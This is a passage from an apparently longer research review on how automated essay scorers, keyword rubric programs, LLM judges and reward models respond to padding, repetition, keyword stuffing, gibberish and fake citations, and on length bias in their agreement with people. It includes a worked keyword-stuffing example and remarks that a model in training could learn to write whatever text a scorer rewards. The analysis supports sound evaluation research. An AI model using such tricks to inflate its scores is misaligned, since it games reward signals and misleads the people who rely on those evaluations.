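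*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes results for 63 essays. Writers expected 30 of them to score too high, and e-rater scored 26 of those higher than the human readers did. The gap was at least one point on the six-point scale for 20 essays and at least three points for three. Writers who aimed for an undeservedly low score succeeded in only 10 of 24 attempts. This was likely harder because anyone can add features that raise the automated score, but writing a good essay without them takes some skill.

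Repetition produced the largest gaps. Some writers pasted the same paragraphs several times, and others reworded the first sentence and shuffled the rest. In a review of earlier tests, *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) mentions a winning entry, probably from this study, that repeated one paragraph 37 times. E-rater also missed faulty logic and rambling when an essay had relevant words and complex sentences.

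The trick essays lowered e-rater's agreement with human readers far more than the readers' agreement with each other. In *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, Burstein and Chodorow had reported average agreement of about 92% both between readers and between readers and e-rater. On the trick essays, the readers' scores were still within a point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater's scores were within a point of the readers' only about 65% of the time.

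These writers had been told how the program worked, so 26 out of 30 is not an estimate for ordinary candidates. The study also doesn't show how many points a repeated paragraph adds, because it compared e-rater's scores with the readers' scores, not with e-rater's scores for the same essays without the repetition.

ETS, which published the study, changed later versions of the program to flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to a human reader. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, the GRE also came to use e-rater only as a check. If its score differs from the first reader's, a second person grades the essay, and only the human grades count towards the result. ETS chose this arrangement partly because e-rater gave essays from mainland China much higher scores than people did. Research in the same volume suggests that e-rater tends to overvalue long essays and occasionally undervalues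 content.

### The BABEL generator and the reply from ETS

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates wrote BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay that looks grammatical but has no meaning. One BABEL essay, which included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration," received 6 out of 6 from e-rater.

Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to an ETS practice site. They scored between 4 and 6, and 16 of them got a 6. BABEL normally produced about 500 words, so Perelman made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. Of the 16 essays that got a 6, 14 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman takes this as evidence that length matters, but it supports that conclusion only if the 22 lower-scoring essays were generally shorter. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports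 that MY Access!, a commercial writing tutor, also gave a BABEL essay a high score, 5.4 out of 6.

ETS later ran a much larger version of the test. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) collected 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 topics across five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version gave many more 3s on three of the tasks, but its scores changed little on a fourth and not at all on the fifth. ETS's own data therefore confirmed Perelman's main finding, although Cahill and colleagues point out that a human reader would catch such essays in a high-stakes exam.

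Cahill and colleagues explain that e-rater uses each feature's value without checking whether it is plausible. BABEL essays have no spelling mistakes, many transitions and a huge number of rare words, so the weighted sum of their features gives them a high score. They then trained a *classifier* (a program that sorts items into categories) on the same features, and it separated BABEL essays from real ones with no errors in 41,260 test cases. The features therefore contained enough information to identify the nonsense essays, but e-rater's weighted sum hid it.

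The classifier flagged only 90 of 434,656 real exam essays, according to the paper's table. (The abstract gives 76, which is the table's figure for one of the five tasks.) Human readers had given 89 of the 90 the lowest grade or judged them impossible to score.

Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no candidate could run BABEL in an exam room. Candidates could still memorise rare words and inflate their sentences, and the detector would probably miss their essays. Cahill and colleagues partly agree, since they expect essays that are only partly nonsense to be harder to identify.

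It is less clear how much stuffing it takes to change a score. Cahill and colleagues describe an ETS experiment by Bejar and colleagues (2014), who replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. The e-rater score stayed the same for 80–90% of the essays. Perelman points out that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. Light stuffing had little effect and complete gibberish scored well, but neither result shows what happens in between. BABEL also changes length, vocabulary and meaning at once, so its scores can't be attributed to any one of them.

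### Later tests with smaller edits

In another study that Cahill and colleagues describe, Higgins and Heilman (2014) made more limited changes to existing texts, altering short exam answers to test the effects of length, words copied from the question and general academic vocabulary. They ran the altered answers through three open-source scoring programs, and some of these simple strategies significantly affected the scores. Some programs were much easier to fool than others, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could estimate how easily a program could be fooled from its design alone. A fitted scorer's behaviour also depends on the essays and grades used to fit it.

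*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) adds true but irrelevant facts to essays, adds false statements, or deletes sentences from the beginning, the end or random places. A good scorer should penalise a false statement more than a true one, and should lower an essay's score when its conclusion is deleted. A keyword scorer would fail the first test because it doesn't check whether statements are true. It might pass the second only because deleting a conclusion can also delete a keyword such as "therefore". *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) calls a scorer overstable if large changes to the text barely affect the score, and oversensitive if small changes affect it strongly.

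Repeating text still raises scores with newer technology. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 experiment in which Ravindran and Choi appended a second copy of each essay to the original and re-scored the doubled text with a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Scores rose by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6, although the second copy added no new information.

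### The 2026 test of an LLM-based scorer

Walsh and Ivan made the same edit, and several others, to answers on their test of personal and professional skills, and got a different result. Their system uses models from the GPT-5 family to check each answer for relevant behaviour, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a regression to convert the findings into a score from 1 to 5. They built the system with 26,571 answers that trained people had graded. The 545 answers in the experiment covered the whole score range and all 30 questions.

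The experiments report each effect as Cohen's *d*, the change in the mean score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Change to the answer | Mean score | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Add a second copy of the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
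| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Corrupt 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Corrupt 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewrite at a US third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewrite at a US thirteenth-grade reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Pair with another question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Pair with a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

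The restatement is the clearest test of padding. It made the answers 77% longer on average and changed the mean score by 0.01 points. Duplication roughly doubled the length and lowered the score, which Walsh and Ivan attribute to a loss of clarity. This contradicts Ravindran and Choi's result. The type of model may not fully explain the difference, because Walsh and Ivan's system was also built to ignore writing skill, and its answers averaged only 54 words.

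The stock sentence was the only added text that raised scores. Since it has some relevant meaning, a small gain isn't necessarily an error. The gain may also be partly noise, because each edited answer was compared with the original's existing score, not with a fresh scoring of the unedited text. Corrupting 10% of the characters also raised the mean, to 3.21 (*d* = 0.09), and typing errors are unlikely to improve an answer. Effects of about 0.1 therefore deserve little weight, and the stock sentence's effect of 0.16 is not much larger.

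Misspelling had little effect on the system's scores until the text was almost unreadable. It is less clear how well the scores resist changes in style. Walsh and Ivan found negligible differences between sets of answers up to about six grade levels apart, but across the full range the mean rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex, a gap of 0.33 points that slightly exceeds the effect of duplication. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, did the rewriting, and the simplest versions were also the shortest, at 42 words compared with 49 for the most complex, so they may have lost some content.

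Scores fell most for off-topic answers. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions about a different skill, the share with the lowest possible score rose from 3.7% to 35.0%. With questions about the same skill, it rose only to 13.2%, and the mean score of 2.38 stayed well above the minimum. So an answer about good teamwork could earn some credit on a teamwork question it didn't answer.

The study covers one system and one test, and both authors work for the company that runs the test. Large changes in individual scores could also cancel out in the averages.

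### What carries over to keyword scorers

The resistance that Walsh and Ivan found depends on a language model reading the answer, so it doesn't carry over to a keyword scorer, whose response to the same edits follows from its rules. A second copy of an answer doubles every raw count but leaves coverage and density unchanged. In the kettle example, duplicating the long answer raises its score from 20 to 21 out of 25, because the extra connectives raise depth to its cap. A third copy lowers the score to 19, because "generally speaking" now appears three times and triggers the larger penalty. Caps and penalties can therefore limit the reward for repetition.

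They offer less protection against stuffing. Suppose someone adds these eleven words to the short kettle answer: "However, therefore, furthermore, should, should, should, cause, problem, solution, risk, benefit." The score rises from 6 to 19, which is above the 70% pass mark, even though any reader would see that the addition is nonsense. The scorer adds up favourable signs without checking whether they make sense together, a fault that Cahill and colleagues also found in e-rater.

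The difference is even larger in the off-topic test. The long kettle answer would also score 20 as a reply to "How do I reset my router?", because none of the five lists depends on the question. Walsh and Ivan's system lowered scores by an average of 1.42 points on a 1–5 scale when an answer was paired with a question about a different skill. Keyword scorers that take their terms from the question, like the benchmark with the superconductivity example, would usually penalise an off-topic answer too.

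The effect sizes from essay scoring do not carry over to keyword rubrics. An essay scorer's weights are fitted to human grades, so its features must have had some relation to those grades in the essays used for fitting. For a hand-written rubric, there is no evidence of such a relation until someone compares its scores with people's judgements. But fitting can also import the graders' own preference for long essays, which a developer writing rules by hand can leave out. A keyword scorer could be more or less sensitive to padding than e-rater, depending on its keyword lists and caps.

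Length is also weaker evidence of ability in a language model than in a student. Cahill and colleagues note that the ability to write well in a timed exam naturally goes with writing more, but a model can produce 1,000 words almost as easily as 100. Gibberish is a greater risk than it was in an exam room, because a model in training could learn to write whatever text the scorer rewards.

Finally, ETS could send a repetitive essay to a human reader and discard e-rater's score. A keyword scorer in an automated pipeline may have no human reviewer, in which case its mistakes enter the results uncorrected.

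## Agreement studies: how well keyword programs match human preferences and LLM judges

The padding and stuffing tests used text that someone had altered or written to mislead a scorer. Most answers a keyword program grades are ordinary, and it might still rank those much as people do. Agreement studies check this with answers that already have a human preference, a human grade or a verdict from an LLM judge. Several found that short programs come surprisingly close to a language model's accuracy, so the case for counting words is stronger than the gibberish essays suggest.

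### ExecRubrics

Dhole and colleagues gave three language models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) a list of criteria, each defined in one sentence, and asked for a Python function for each criterion. Each model wrote one version in plain Python, one that could call the text-processing libraries NLTK and spaCy, and one with a larger set of ready-made checks, such as readability scores and table detection. This made nine variants for each dataset. Each program adds its functions' scores with equal weight, and the answer with the higher total wins.

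The table shows preference accuracy on the three datasets. A coin flip would score .50.

| | HealthBench (medical) | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 255 | 94 | 300 |
| Best of the nine programs | .53 | .91 | .75 |
| Average of the nine | .48 | .80 | .66 |
| Worst of the nine | .40 | .67 | .58 |
| Qwen3-30B with the written rubric | .52 | .76 | .62 |
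| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | .64 | .90 | .79 |

On arguments and general requests, the programs' scores clearly reflected something that people value. Even the worst program did better than chance, and the best one on ArgQuality got one more pair right than GPT-5.5 did.

But the top row shows the best variant for each dataset, chosen after the results were known, and a different variant won each time. Claude's program with the ready-made checks scored .91 on arguments and .42 on medical answers. A developer who has to choose a variant in advance should expect a score closer to the average. GPT-5.5's plain programs would have been a safe choice, with .53, .81 and .64, slightly above the written rubric on every dataset. Adding NLTK and spaCy raised accuracy over plain Python in only two of nine comparisons, although the larger set of checks did so in seven.

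The best of the nine programs scored .53 on HealthBench, which is indistinguishable from chance. If all nine had guessed independently at random on the 255 pairs, the best would have scored about .55 on average. The programs probably agree with each other more than random guessers would, which lowers the best score expected by chance, but even one program guessing at random could easily score .53. The written rubric did no better, and only GPT-5.5 found a clear difference between the answers.

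In the HealthBench pairs, a physician wrote the "preferred" answer, and a model generated the other from a rubric that didn't fit the question. Nobody compared the two answers and chose one, so the score measures how well a program detects where an answer came from.

The paper prints Claude's medical program, which scored .42, in full and calls it the strongest example of a program that makes real use of its tools. Some of its sensible-looking rules would misfire on a careful answer. For example, it takes away half of the three points for consistency if an answer contains both words of an opposing pair, such as "safe" and "dangerous". An answer that explains when a drug is safe and when it is dangerous would lose those points, and a long answer is more likely to contain both words. The paper doesn't establish why the program did so badly, but the result shows that readable rules don't necessarily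 work.

The comparison with the written rubric overstates the programs' advantage because the accuracy formula counts a tie as a miss. A judge that answers yes or no to 14 criteria can produce only 15 different totals, so it ties fairly often. Qwen3-30B tied on 8 of the 94 argument pairs, and half credit for those ties would raise its accuracy from .76 to .80, the same as the average program. Half credit would also help the programs when they tie, but they award fractions of a point and so probably tie less often. Qwen3-14B reached 90% on the 1-to-10 scale, so the choice of judge and grading scale matters even more than the treatment of ties.

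#### The missing length baseline

Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a length-only baseline or a comparison restricted to pairs of similar length, so readers can't tell from the published figures how much of the .91 or the .75 a word counter alone would have achieved.

A baseline that scored only length might have achieved substantial agreement. The paper prints three of the 14 functions that GPT-5.5 wrote for ArgQuality, and all three contain rules about word count. Together, those rules can add five points out of 30 as an argument grows from 29 words to 70, without counting any points from the word lists. In HelpSteer, verbosity is one of the five criteria and has the same weight as correctness. If the generated programs give wordier answers more points for verbosity, they reward length by design.

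The human grades may have the same bias. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained a system to predict 15 dimensions of argument quality from the text alone. They reported moderate success but warned that "length bias in the corpus impedes full validity". Their corpus was probably ArgQuality, which Wachsmuth and others had released three years earlier with a nearly identical list of dimensions.

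Besides the risk of gaming, Dhole and colleagues raise one concern, that the models that wrote the programs may have memorised parts of HelpSteer and ArgQuality, which are public.

### Larger tests of generated programs

Asking a model to write its judgement as code is a slightly older idea. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had GPT-4o write Python judges, including their keyword lists, though some of the judges also called small neural networks.

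Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, select programs before testing them, which avoids picking a winner afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 candidate programs based on ten rubrics. For each of five preference datasets, the researchers used 500 labelled pairs to discard programs that did worse than chance and keep the most accurate. They then tested these on up to 5,000 other pairs. Each program votes for an answer or abstains if its two scores are too close, and a statistical model weights the votes by each program's estimated reliability.

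These committees, all with fewer than 20 programs, agreed with the preference labels 78.11% of the time on average, compared with 85.72% for GPT-5 in thinking mode. The programs did about as well as OLMo-2-13B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, and ran 47 times as fast. When the system used a smaller OLMo model only for the pairs on which the programs disagreed, it was 5% more accurate than that model alone and 2.9 times as fast.

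This evidence is better than that in *ExecRubrics* because the samples are much larger and the selection used separate data. However, not all of these programs are keyword scorers. One printed example measures how far the vocabulary drifts over an answer. Selecting programs by agreement can also introduce a length bias, much as fitting e-rater to human grades did. If the labels in a dataset favour longer answers, programs that reward length will be among those selected.

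*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to search results. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three programs for each search topic, and each program graded every document for relevance. The final grade was the average of the three, rounded down because individual programs tended to grade too generously. Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and running them cost nothing more.

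The team compared the grades with those of trained assessors at NIST, the US standards institute. On three collections of documents, the programs agreed with the assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. That result calls for some caution, because the team had developed its prompts on two of those collections and used the third as a pilot. A version of the method that also used up to 16 human labels per topic did well on all seven collections, including four the team had kept for testing. On each, it either beat LLM judges given the same labels or came within about 0.05 of them on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

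Search relevance is easier to score by counting keywords than "depth" is, because the keywords come from the topic. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program checks for the organisation's name and for a sentence about its founding that contains 1865 or 1878. It also estimates how much of the passage is unrelated to the query, and withholds the top grade if that share is 45% or more. Padding a passage with unrelated text can therefore lower its grade.

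### A keyword benchmark that limits length

The Japanese benchmark with the superconductivity question, pfgen-bench, also takes its keywords from the question. *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* describes 50 school-level questions, each with an answer of about 100 Japanese characters (40 to 50 English words). The total score is the average of three parts. "Helpfulness" is the share of required terms in the answer. "Fluency" and "truthfulness" compare short runs of characters in the answer with those in 1,000 reference answers per question, which three Japanese language models generated.

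The developers noticed that a longer answer would collect more matches, and added a discount. If *I* is the number of characters, the discount factor is

$$d(I) = 1 - \frac{\max(I - 100,\ 0)}{50}$$

An answer keeps its full score up to 100 characters, half of it at 125 and nothing at 150. For helpfulness, the program tries cutting a long answer at every length from 100 characters upwards and keeps the best result:

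$$H = \max_{100 \le I \le L} d(I)\, h(I)$$

Here *L* is the full length of the answer and *h*(*I*) is the share of required terms in its first *I* characters. Suppose a question has four required terms and an answer includes three of them in its first 100 characters. Cutting the answer there gives a score of 0.75. If the fourth term is complete by character 105, cutting at that point raises the score to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it isn't complete until character 120, cutting there would give only 0.6, so the program keeps the 0.75. In this example, the fourth term raises the score only if it is complete within the first 112 characters.

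Extra text never lowers the helpfulness score, and after a few more words it can't raise the score either. The fluency score is stricter because the program applies the discount to the whole answer without truncating it, so any answer of 150 characters or more gets zero for fluency.

The total score agreed very closely with grades from GPT-4o. Across 50 models, the correlation was 0.9896. Length is unlikely to explain this in the usual way, since the benchmark gives so little credit for writing more. The prompt also tells each model to match the style and length of 20 example answers. This makes pfgen-bench the best case for a scorer that relies partly on keywords, although a few features of the test make high agreement easier to reach:

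- The correlation compares whole models, after averaging over 50 questions and, for most models, 100 answers to each. Errors on single answers largely cancel out. The score could rank 50 models almost perfectly and still often pick the worse of two answers from similar models.
- The models differ enormously in quality. In the published list, scores run from 0.39 for an early Mixtral model to 0.93 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and almost any measure related to competence would put those two in the right order.
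- GPT-4o saw a handwritten sample answer for each question and began by comparing the model's answer with it. Those sample answers contain every required term, so the judge and the keyword list were both checking for much the same content.
- The 0.9896 belongs to the total score, and the required terms supply only a third of that.

The required terms seem to add information that the truthfulness score doesn't capture. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have the same truthfulness score, 0.980, but GPT-4o covers 69% of the terms and Gemini 38%. But the reference answers cover only about half of the terms, even after the developers filtered them for errors. A correct answer can therefore score low on helpfulness because it contains different facts from the ones chosen by the person who wrote the list.

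Across 37 models, correlations with two other Japanese benchmarks were lower but still above 0.7. The developers limit their claims to questions with a narrow range of good answers, and say that tasks such as generating ideas would need a different approach. Breadth, depth and actionability scorers are usually meant for such open-ended tasks.

### When word overlap punishes length

A word-based score can also go wrong in the other direction. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI team, 2026) tested how accurately 14 vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) describe pictures. It used 4,870 images, each with three human-written reference captions, and measured precision in two ways.

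The cheap method extracts the content words from a model's caption and checks how many also appear in the reference captions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{content words also found in the references}}{\text{all content words in the caption}}$$

The other method uses an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which splits the caption into separate factual claims and labels each one as supported by the references, unsupported, or impossible to check against them. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of supported and unsupported claims.

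Word overlap ranked Qwen3.5-4B last of the 14 models, with a precision of 0.313, while the judge ranked it first, with 0.879. Across all 14 models, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.018).

The cause was precision's denominator, which counts every content word in the caption. Qwen3.5-4B wrote captions of about 5,200 characters that included notes on how to approach the task. The overlap method counted words such as "identify", "subject" and "analysis" as unsupported because they rarely appear in human captions, even though they are not claims about the picture. A caption with 50 content words, 30 of which are in the references, has a precision of 0.60. Adding 50 content words of commentary, five of which match, lowers precision to 0.35 although the caption makes no new false claim.

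The number of claims in a caption grows much more slowly than its word count. Qwen3.5-4B's captions were seven times as long as InternVL3.5-4B's but contained only 1.35 times as many claims. Scoring by word overlap therefore made longer captions appear to contain far more invented detail. A model's caption length had a correlation of 0.94 with its apparent error rate under word overlap, but the judge's scores showed no such pattern.

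The judge's verdicts are open to question because it compared captions with the references without access to the images, although the team checked 200 verdicts against the images by hand. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in promoting brief models, yet the judge rated the wordiest competitor highest, which makes the result more believable. A user might reasonably prefer a caption without 4,000 characters of preamble, but the overlap score was supposed to measure accuracy, not concision.

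Density in a keyword scorer has the same weakness, while coverage favours long text. On another captioning test, which checks whether a caption mentions particular objects, the wordy Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.803 and DatologyAI's concise model of similar size scored 0.672. The team notes that verbose models tend to cover more targets. A word-based score can therefore favour short or long text, depending on whether the program divides by the text's length or by the number of targets.

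### Agreement that comes from length

A scorer can agree with people because both tend to favour longer answers. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in a share *p* of pairs, and the scorer gives the longer answer more points in a share *q*. If the two have nothing else in common, they will still agree in

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

of all pairs. With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.9, that is 66%. The average program in *ExecRubrics* also reached 66% on HelpSteer. The paper gives neither share for that dataset, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that a result of this size needs no understanding of the answers at all.

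People often favour longer responses. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly associated with people's ratings of AI responses than any other feature, and lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings. A program that gives points for words and bullets could match those ratings without assessing content, and its accuracy wouldn't show how much of the agreement reflected how good the responses were.

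Length can explain much more in some datasets than in others. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs of deliberately different quality and asked annotators to choose between them. The annotators preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, while always picking the longer one would have been right 99.3% of the time. *JudgmentBench* later had annotators judge pairs again with the lengths reversed, but cautions that rewriting an output to a new length may also change its quality.

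At the other extreme, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested simple rules, including always picking the longer reply, on its own preference pairs. The rules were right only 51.8% to 52.9% of the time. A keyword program that reached 75% on those pairs would have to use something besides length.

An accuracy of 75% can therefore be a good result on one dataset and a poor one on another. On ArgQuality, the best program chose correctly in 86 of 94 pairs. If always picking the longer argument were right in 56 pairs, the program would have gained 30 over that rule, and its word lists would account for most of the gain. If the rule were right in 80, the program would have gained only six pairs with thousands of characters of generated code.

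## How LLM judges respond to length, by comparison

Replacing a keyword program with an LLM judge does not necessarily remove length bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, trace the problem to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that models judging chat assistants preferred longer answers, and Saito and colleagues found that they did so more than people. AlpacaEval, a ranking of language models that uses an LLM judge, later gained a correction for length.

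Some newer judges still favour the longer of two equivalent answers, while others choose an answer less often once it is padded.

### Expanding an answer without adding facts

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers, each a base answer and an expanded version. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which were meant to elaborate without adding new facts, so Soumik treated a tie as the correct verdict. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178.

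The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1, and one that declared only ties would score 0.

Another 25 pairs tested whether the judges could recognise a complete answer. Each pair contained a full answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut off at about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was the better one.

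| Judge | Bias, short prompt | Bias, step-by-step prompt | Bias, combined prompt | Chose the complete answer, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the short prompt, Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20 more. Claude chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, and GPT-4o in two more. The small differences for Claude and GPT-4o could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that either model prefers short answers, but neither had the strong preference for long ones that Llama and Gemini Pro had.

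The results on the cut-off answers don't rule out a preference for length alone in Llama and the two Gemini models, although Soumik argues that they do. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have got all 25 of those pairs right. But GPT-4o and Claude usually chose the complete answer despite having no general preference for long ones, so they must have detected that something was missing from the other.

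The test's materials are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" version was shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer, so the test still measures a preference for length, but expansion lengthened the answer in only 34 pairs. The paper's results also contradict one of its four main claims, that all the judges preferred concise answers.

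#### The effect of the prompt

The short prompt required only a verdict and a reason. The step-by-step prompt required an analysis first. The combined prompt required an analysis and scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth. Soumik ran the combined prompt twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

Averaged over the five judges, the bias rose from +0.18 with the short prompt to +0.30 with the step-by-step prompt and +0.33 with the combined one. GPT-4o went from neutral to choosing the longer answer in 14 more pairs than the shorter one. Naming completeness and reasoning depth in the prompt may have encouraged this, since an elaborated answer can easily seem to have both. But the step-by-step prompt, which named no criteria, had nearly the same effect on GPT-4o.

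Soumik found that the combined prompt also raised some judges' agreement with human preferences on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash. All three also moved further towards the longer answer on the expansion pairs. A developer who picks the prompt with the highest human agreement may therefore pick one that favours length, as can happen when selecting keyword programs by agreement.

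### Padding that costs an answer votes

All five of the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested as judges penalised padding. The test used 500 maths and science questions from CALM, a benchmark of biases in LLM judges. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each question, one clear and one clumsy, then padded one of them with redundant phrases, under instructions to add no new information. The judges' prompt included an instruction not to let length influence their verdict.

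One question asks for the price of a pen, given the prices of a book and a magazine. The clear answer is 41 words long. The padded answer is 79, adding phrases like "interestingly enough" and "it can be firmly concluded that". The clumsy answer gives the same price but calls it "the mag minus a buck".

The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often each judge chose an answer after the padding.

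| Judge | Clumsy answer padded | Clear answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose either answer more often when it was padded. The 2026 judges chose a padded answer less often, but this is visible only in the right-hand column, where the clear answer was padded. Before padding, they already chose the clear answer about 94–98% of the time, so padding the clumsy answer could hardly lower its share. CALM pads only the worse answer, so its test alone would have shown almost no effect of padding on the 2026 judges.

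It is less certain that the judges are wrong to react this way. Clear, concise language was part of what made the better answer better, and padding removes some of that. But a judge that changed its verdict preferred "the mag minus a buck" to a wordy but orderly explanation, and some readers would not. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people compare the padded answers with the clumsy ones, and they acknowledge that the rewrites may have changed more than the intended property. The experiment shows that these judges penalize padding, but it does not establish how much of the penalty is justified.

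Invented citations produced a similar reversal. Adding a fake reference to an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose it more often, by 6 to 12 points, but made the 2026 judges choose it less often, by 14 to 39 points. A keyword scorer that gives credit for references would score the answer with the fake reference higher, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, because it doesn't check whether a source exists.

### Why the two experiments disagree

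The two studies used different judges, except for GPT-4o. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, before the 2026 models existed. GPT-4o was close to neutral in both studies, at −0.04 on the expansion pairs and +2 and −4 points in the padding test. This is consistent with the models accounting for the disagreement, but one neutral model is weak evidence. Google's Flash models went from +0.24 in version 2.5 to −11 points in version 3.8, but the test changed along with the model.

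The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Soumik's results show that the prompt alone can make a neutral judge favor length. Lukassen and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to ignore length but also lists "depth" and "level of detail" among the things to consider. The instruction to ignore length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo received it too and still rewarded padding.

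The judges also faced different choices in the two tests. On the expansion pairs, they compared an answer with a longer version of itself, so the two differed mainly in length and style. In the padding test, the alternative was a separate answer of lower quality. A judge could use length to choose between nearly equal answers and still penalize padding in an answer it would otherwise choose.

Tie rates offer some support for this. People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench comparisons a tie. With the short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 98 times, and the other four judges 12 to 17 times each. A judge that rarely declares a tie has to pick a winner even when two answers are about equally good, and may use length to do so. Claude, which declared ties about as often as people did, did not prefer longer answers. But GPT-4o rarely declared ties and was also neutral on length, so tie-breaking is at most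 part of the explanation.

The two studies also added different kinds of text. Soumik's expansions elaborated on the base answer, which might help a reader who found that answer too brief. Lukassen and colleagues asked for redundant phrases. Both can be called padding, but a judge could reasonably treat them differently.

Further training can change how a model responds to padding. Lukassen and colleagues also tested *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Two of these, Clef and Perplexity Decider, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. When padded, the clear answer lost 10 points with Qwen3.8-27B itself, 6 with Clef and only 1 with Perplexity Decider. The decision models also received the request in a different form and gave no explanation, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

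Running the same judges on both sets of pairs, with both prompts, would show how much each of these factors contributes. Until someone does this, knowing which model is the judge isn't enough to predict whether padding will help or hurt an answer.

### Reward models

*One Bias After Another* found both reactions among five reward models. Each maths problem in the study had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477). A reward model without length bias should prefer the verbose correct answer to the wrong one as often as it prefers the shorter correct answer to the wrong one.

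The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at choosing between a right and a wrong answer of normal length. It chose the right answer at a high rate when that answer was verbose. Because it otherwise performed at chance on these problems, this improvement almost certainly came from the answer's length.

Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer a wrong answer if the correct one was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and according to the study, such efforts can overcorrect. The same may have happened to the 2026 judges, but no published experiment connects their reaction to padding with a particular change in training.

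This test is easier to interpret than the one with the clumsy answers. Some readers may prefer a short clumsy answer to a long clear one, but a reward model that picks a wrong sum because the right one is wordy has made a mistake.

The same study added a hedge, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", to the start of some answers. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged one, although the hedged answer is more useful because it warns the reader that it may be wrong. Keyword scorers that deduct points for hedging have the same weakness, but their developers chose the penalty.

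### Judges that apply a rubric

A judge with a list of specific criteria has less room for overall impressions, which might reduce length bias. The evidence is mixed, mainly because long answers often meet more criteria.

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 research tasks, each with 20 to 43 criteria written by people. A judge decides whether a report satisfies each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and the score is a weighted sum of these judgments. Criteria for faults such as errors, irrelevance and verbosity have negative weights, so padding can lower a report's score.

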